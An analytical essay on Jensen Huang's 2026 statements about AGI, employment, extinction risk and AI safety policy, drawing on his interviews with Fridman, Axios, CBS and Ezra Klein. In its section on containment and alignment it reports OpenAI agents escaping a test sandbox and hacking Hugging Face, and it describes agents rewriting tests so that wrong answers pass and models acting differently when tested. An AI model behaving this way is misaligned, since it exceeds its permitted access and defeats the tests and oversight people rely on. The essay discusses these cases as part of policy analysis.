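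He was milder that same week in *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), on All-In, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Asked what he would have advised Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon, Huang praised the company's technology and its focus on safety, and said that "warning is good, scaring is less good". He objected to catastrophic predictions with "no evidence of it happening". The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody can have evidence of a catastrophe happening until it happens. People can, however, look for evidence that systems are gaining the abilities a catastrophe would need. A month later Anthropic was withholding Mythos for that kind of reason.

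In May, Quick asked Huang whether Hinton, who had estimated a 20 to 30% chance that AI ends human existence, was wrong that there was any chance or only wrong about the percentage. Huang said Hinton was "completely wrong that a whole bunch of smart people aren't working to prevent that". But Hinton's estimate could be right even if many people are working on prevention. Huang claimed, without giving a source, that ten times as many people work on keeping AI safe as on making it smarter. He counted work on stopping hallucinations and "producing useful work" as safety, a definition that would cover most product engineers. He gave no odds of his own then, but later in the year he put them at zero.

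He also rejected the idea that nobody understands how AI works, asking, "If we don't know how it's built, how do we keep making it better?" But farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. On All-In he had made the more defensible claim that "we understand a lot of things about this technology".

### "I think we've achieved AGI"

Huang made his best-known remark of the spring on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman, a computer scientist who conducts long interviews with scientists and executives, proposed defining AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that could do Huang's job. It would have to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

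Huang reached this answer by reading the definition very literally. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. An AI agent might make a small app that a few billion people each pay 50 cents to use, and then go out of business. Two billion customers would bring in a billion dollars, but that is revenue, not what the company is worth. Huang said only that this was possible and named no AI that had done it. He then put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so he did not think AI could do his job in the ordinary sense.

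Huang had used an easier test before. In November 2023 he told the *New York Times* DealBook conference that AGI would arrive within about five years, if it meant software that could do fairly well on tests of human intelligence. He gave the same five-year estimate at Stanford in March 2024. His declaration to Fridman came nearly three years earlier than he had first predicted, but he had changed the test from passing exams to making a company briefly valuable. On No Priors he had said that nobody has a reasonable ability to build "god AI", his term for a single system that masters human language, genomes, proteins and physics "all supremely well", as Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry* quotes him. That is compatible with his claim to Fridman because he defines AGI as something far less capable than god AI.

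Later in the Fridman interview, Huang argued that intelligence is becoming a commodity and that people shouldn't be anxious about it. He said that about 60 people report directly to him and that each knows more about their field than he does. They are "all superhuman to me", yet he, a former dishwasher, directs them. This is a good argument that the cleverest person in the room isn't always the most useful. But it is reassuring about AI only if superhuman systems will take direction as his staff do, which people who worry about losing control are unsure of.

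### Tasks, purposes and radiologists

Huang's argument about jobs had become more precise since Acquired, where he said that companies with more ideas would hire more people. He now separated the tasks in a job from its purpose. AI may automate the tasks, he said, but people still have to pursue the purpose. To support this, he told the same story about radiologists to Rogan, No Priors, Fridman, All-In and the Milken Institute.

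Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Huang says Hinton was right about the technology, which he calls "completely superhuman", but wrong about the jobs. He argues that studying scans is a task radiologists do, while the job's purpose is to diagnose disease. In his account, faster reading lets a hospital do more scans and treat more patients, so it earns more and hires more radiologists.

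Radiologists have done well. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. But she also found that models which excel in tests often do worse in real hospitals, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. If AI still can't take over that task, the number of radiologists is weak evidence of what will happen to a job when it can.

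Suppose 100 radiologists each read 50 scans a day, or 5,000 in total, and AI doubles the number each can read. The hospitals then need only 50 radiologists for the same work. They need 75 if demand rises to 7,500 scans, and all 100 if it doubles to 10,000. They hire more only if demand rises above that. If AI automates only a third of a radiologist's time, each can read 50% more scans, so demand has to grow by 50% for all 100 to keep their jobs.

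Huang knows that his argument depends on demand. He told Quick that if today's work were all people ever wanted to do, "then I'll concede", and automation would put more and more people out of work. He is surely right that people want more than they have. But unless demand grows fast enough in each occupation, the people in it will have to move to another. Demand for tax returns, for example, may not double even if human ambition is endless.

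The best evidence for his view may be Nvidia itself. He told Stratechery that all its software engineers now use AI coding agents and that many "haven't generated a line of code in a while". Yet Nvidia grew from around 30,000 employees in late 2024 to 43,000 by March 2026, and Huang expects to hire more engineers. He also told All-In that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of AI. But hardly any other employer's sales have been growing as fast as Nvidia's.

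### Chauffeurs, builders and graduates

On All-In, co-host Jason Calacanis said that 10 to 15 million Americans drive for a living and that machines would take over all of that work. Huang replied that many chauffeurs would stay behind the wheel of a self-driving car and become a "mobility assistant", helping with luggage and making arrangements. That may happen at the expensive end of the market, but most professional drivers move freight or strangers, and a main reason for companies to buy driverless vehicles is to stop paying drivers.

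His answer on No Priors was stronger. He said that the world is already short of truck drivers and factory workers, that populations are ageing, and that robots would fill the gap. He also expected a billion robots to need "the largest repair industry on the planet". That industry could employ many people, unless robots learn to do the repairs too.

He also counts the jobs that come from building AI. He told No Priors that electricians' pay was doubling, and the Milken Institute that new factories had created hundreds of thousands of jobs "for the next four or five years". Those jobs are real, but by his own estimate many are temporary. He went too far when he said the $100 billion that investors had put into start-ups the previous year "all went to jobs". Minutes earlier he had described AI companies racing to get more computing capacity, and much of that spending goes to Nvidia.

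Huang accepts that some jobs will disappear. "If your job is the task", he told Fridman, AI is very likely to disrupt it. It is hard to tell in advance which jobs those are, because almost any job has a purpose if you describe it generously enough. He told No Priors that a lawyer's purpose is to resolve conflict and protect the client, and that reading contracts is only a task. That describes a senior partner well, but law firms hire their newest lawyers largely to read contracts. In many professions, beginners are paid to do the tasks while they learn the rest of the job.

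Huang and Amodei disagree most directly about jobs. According to TechSpot, Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed "with almost everything" Amodei said.

The early evidence partly supported both Huang and Amodei. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published a study of American payroll records. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while older people in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Among software developers of that age, employment was down by nearly 20% from its peak. Huang told the Milken Institute that software jobs are rising, but the total can rise while jobs for beginners fall. Two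 months after the Stanford study, the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the American labour market as a whole. The 13% relative fall is far smaller than Amodei forecast, but it is in the part of the workforce he had warned about.

Huang still advises young people to learn to use AI. He told Fridman that he would choose a graduate who knows how to use it over one who doesn't. This is sensible advice for an individual graduate competing for a job, but it doesn't create another job, and the advantage disappears once every graduate follows it.

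## Extinction and control: Axios, CBS and Ezra Klein, July to September 2026

By the summer of 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI were coming from the companies that buy Huang's chips. He answered them in an hour-long interview with the news site Axios in July, in another with CBS in September, and in an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* on 23 September. He went further with Klein than he ever had in saying what a lab should do with a system it can't control.

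### "Science fiction" in Washington

Axios' Mike Allen met Huang in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new part of a factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia. The interview came out on 23 July. Huang wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and said the same of the forecast that it would destroy half of American jobs.

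His reasons, as Axios reported them, were mostly about competition with other countries. He thought an overreaction could slow AI adoption and make the United States lose its edge, and that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that haven't happened.

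Consulting more people is good advice, and it applies to Huang too, since he has a lot of influence with the Trump administration. Waiting for a scenario to happen makes sense for harms a country can survive and correct, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, but not for extinction.

Huang also repeated his charge that some companies want the government to write regulations "to their advantage". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) noted that he did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, and that Nvidia is a major supplier to both.

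### What the "0% chance" covered

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huang rejected that date in an interview with Jo Ling Kent of CBS News, which released an excerpt on 18 September and scheduled the rest for 20 September. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world." He added that there was "a 0% chance" of it.

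Huang was talking only about the end of the world by 2030. He gave no odds for 2035, or for a disaster that kills millions of people but not everyone. With barely four years to go, a very low probability for 2030 is easy to defend, but zero is not. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that the labs don't use zero. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds because they are uncertain.

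Dina also thought that Huang had reversed himself. At the All-In Summit in mid-September, President Trump phoned Huang on stage and called the fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't adopt the word, and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In the CBS excerpt, he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. But Dina wrote before the full interview came out, in which Huang added a condition: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." That is compatible with what he said at the summit, but it leaves open who decides how fast is too fast, which is most of what he and the labs disagree about.

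He was less careful about motives. He said the warnings made no sense coming from people who build AI, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added that he didn't know what the reasons were. He had recently suggested several. In July he said that some companies wanted favourable regulations. On 10 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference, he said there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. Axios quotes him asking, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He told CBS that the companies were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from the ones they have.

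An exemption from antitrust law might fit both the July and the September versions, since it would be both a favourable rule and relief from an old one. But none of these motives is a good fit for Coxon, who had just given up a job at Anthropic. Huang also left out a simpler explanation, that people can sincerely fear a technology and still build it because they expect someone else to build it if they stop. More than a thousand AI company employees had said something similar in July.

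### Containment and alignment

Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara. Dina (2026) writes in *'Don't ship the product'* that much of the conversation was about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Huang said the incident had revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Containment means that testers have to isolate agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that a program should not be able to escape. He described alignment as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese-language report of the interview for Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing adds that Huang sees AI as software with an objective and no will of its own.

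This division is useful because each half can make up for failures in the other. An agent that tries to break into another company's servers does no damage if the sandbox holds, and a weak sandbox matters less if the agent never tries. Huang is also right that nobody needs to suppose the software has a will, because a program that searches for any route to its goal can come across a break-in without wanting anything. Many of the people he calls doomers would agree, and it is one reason they worry.

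Both halves have limits. Customers buy agents to read their email, change their code and use the web, so much of the isolation has to end when the product ships. After that, safety depends much more on alignment, and developers can only rule out what they have thought of. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests and forbids it to delete any of them. The agent could still rewrite the tests so that wrong answers count as right. The developer can forbid that too, after finding out. But a prohibition influences a language model's behavior without making the forbidden action impossible, so the model will usually follow it but may not always.

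### "Don't ship the product"

Huang's advice to companies that were unsure of their systems was "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." He said that if labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" because "the damage is too great".

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) gives the longer quotation, which makes the condition clear. Huang thinks engineers can solve containment, so in his view no lab needs to shut, and he was not calling for OpenAI to close. Still, although he had told Axios in July that talk of the end of humanity was nonsense, he now accepted that an experiment could be too dangerous to run.

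The rule about shipping would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out during a test. The rule about shutting labs does cover tests, but it applies only if a lab cannot contain its experiments, and OpenAI could say that better isolation would have worked and carry on. Both rules also rely on the lab's own judgement, and Klein doubted that the labs could be trusted to police themselves. Even an honest lab may not know that its system is unsafe. If three months of testing turn up no serious fault, the lab can't tell whether there is none or the tests missed it.

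Klein's other objection was that rivals make restraint difficult. He pointed to a letter by employees of the leading AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in July and more than 1,300 by the time of the interview. The signatories include company leaders such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but does not call for a slowdown now.

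Huang didn't accept the premise. "These are companies with agency," he said, and he couldn't believe that the American people were "pushing them to launch untested products". But the letter is about pressure from competitors, not the public. Suppose two labs both want six more months of testing, but a lab that waits alone will lose its customers and best researchers to the other. Both may well release early, although each was free to wait and neither wanted this result.

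Huang's own figures suggest how strong the pressure can be. Dong reports him saying that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year. A lab that rents one pays $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion for each month it holds back a new model. It can keep selling its old model in the meantime, but perhaps not for long if a rival has a better one.

### Liability, antitrust and existing law

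Huang told Klein that some chief executives were saying they needed exemptions from antitrust and product liability law before they could slow down, a request he had not come across before. The two requests deserve different answers. No company needs an antitrust exemption to slow down by itself, but it may need one to agree with its competitors that they will all slow down. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit for agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs call the plan self-serving. They may be wrong, but antitrust law exists largely to stop big companies from agreeing on how hard to compete, so Huang has reason to want more than the companies' word that this agreement is different.

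His case is stronger on product liability. A lab that wants more time to make its product safe does not obviously need protection from lawsuits over unsafe products. The employees ask for neither exemption in their letter.

Huang's alternative is to use existing law. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein, adding that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. Trump had taken the same position days earlier. Existing law works reasonably well for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where everyone knows who did the damage and who suffered it. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face. Liability works less well as the damage grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

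Huang's preference for product liability also conflicts with his own last resort, which is to shut a lab before its experiment escapes. Liability mostly takes effect after the harm. To stop a lab before then, someone needs the right to inspect it and the power to order it to stop, and that sounds much more like the new regulation he opposes.

AI that improves itself is a hard case for Huang's approach, because a lab could use such a system for months without releasing anything. In 2023 he wanted people to test and release each new version, and in 2026 he broadly kept to that position. Dong reports that Huang told Klein Nvidia would never provide computing power to a system evaluated without people. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, people can remain formally involved in the evaluation while understanding less and less of what they approve.

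### Would chip testing work on AI?

Although Huang called fears of extinction a "distraction", he agreed with the labs' employees on some safety questions. He supported third-party safety auditors, as Amodei does. He also told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expected the labs' balance to reverse and said their compute for evaluation could grow tenfold.

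This is hard to reconcile with his claim in May that ten times as many people work on AI safety as on capability. The September version is more believable, because his earlier count included most product engineering. Nvidia would sell the chips for the extra evaluation, so Huang would lose nothing by the proposal, but it may still be a good one.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's methods would work for a lab. Chip designers test so heavily because mistakes in finished silicon are hard to repair, and they have a written specification to test against. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, too many to try. But every pair has exactly one right answer, and engineers can prove mathematically that the circuit will always produce it. They do this on a simulated design, before a factory makes the chip.

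Nobody can write a specification like that for an AI agent. If a company asks one to cut its cloud-computing bill, no engineer can list in advance all the acceptable ways to do it and all the unacceptable ones, such as deleting the backups. Developers also train a model rather than design its internals line by line, so they find out what it does only after training, when the test itself may be dangerous. Unlike a multiplier circuit, a language model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

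Labs could still copy Nvidia's habits by giving testers most of the budget, keeping them independent of the people who build the models, and holding a product back until it passes. They would surely find more faults, but they would not get the assurance that a chip designer gets, because they could not know how many remained.

Outside auditors help with a different problem, which is that a lab under pressure may not look very hard. Regulators place examiners inside large banks for a similar reason. But unlike a bank, which can't refuse its examiners, a lab that invites auditors voluntarily can limit what they see.

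### Hinton's 10%

Klein also asked about Geoffrey Hinton's latest estimate of the danger. Dina reports it as a 10% chance of societal destruction, while Scribner reports it in *Enough predictions* (2026) as a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said, "It's not grounded on research," and that he would tell Hinton it was "irresponsible to say all that".

Huang has a point about the number. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. In May, Quick had given Huang a figure of 20 to 30% for the end of human existence. The estimate is not a measurement, since it varies this much and refers to different outcomes in different interviews.

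But even if Hinton's 10% has no scientific basis, the risk may not be zero. If an engineer guessed that a bridge of a completely new design had a one in ten chance of collapsing, but had no calculation to support the guess, people would not assume the bridge was safe. They would want somebody to do the calculation, and would probably keep the bridge closed until then. Huang's own estimate of zero, which CBS had released five days before the Klein episode, had no more research behind it than Hinton's 10%. It was easier to defend only because it did not extend past 2030.

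Huang also argued that the doomers' "track record is literally horrible", citing Hinton's old advice about radiologists. A bad miss is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but Hinton was wrong about hospitals and jobs, and Huang says Hinton was right about the technology. A record of failed extinction forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

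He also said that alarming predictions are "hurtful" because they could scare young people out of going to college for jobs they think AI will take. That may well be true, and it is a reason for Hinton to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on whether his predictions are right.

### Could Huang slow AI down?

Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, noted that the Klein interview came out as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Some observers admired Huang for staying out of such warnings. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Jensen Huang’s Pragmatic AI Outlook vs Peers*, written shortly before the CBS and Klein interviews, contrasted rival executives who "fret via essays" with Huang, who carries out his plans with "pragmatic precision". That is praise for how Huang runs Nvidia, and it doesn't show that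 he is right about what customers will do with its chips.

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios in September that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting what he profits from. But he also thought Huang was "genuinely a techno-optimist", and would be more credible if he acknowledged other people's fears and explained why they should be less afraid. Huang did some of this with Klein two weeks later. He discussed sandboxes, auditors and testing budgets, which gave worried listeners something to examine, unlike his earlier remark about "complete nonsense".

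On 16 October the podcast Search Engine released *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026), an episode about Huang that draws on Stephen Witt's biography. In the episode description, the show calls Huang "arguably the one person who could slow down the AI race" and asks whether his confidence that AI is safe comes from "conviction, insulation, salesmanship, or something else".

Huang probably could slow AI development for a while. Most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, and no competitor could replace them in a few months. But Google makes its own chips, Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds, and the factories that now produce Nvidia's designs would soon make other companies' designs instead. Nvidia's shareholders would also object if he refused to sell to the company's best customers.

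A narrower refusal would be more realistic, along the lines of what Huang reportedly told Klein about systems that no person evaluates. It would require Nvidia to know what its customers, and the companies that rent from them, are doing with the chips. At the Senate hearing in December, Huang called just identifying such renters "a real problem".
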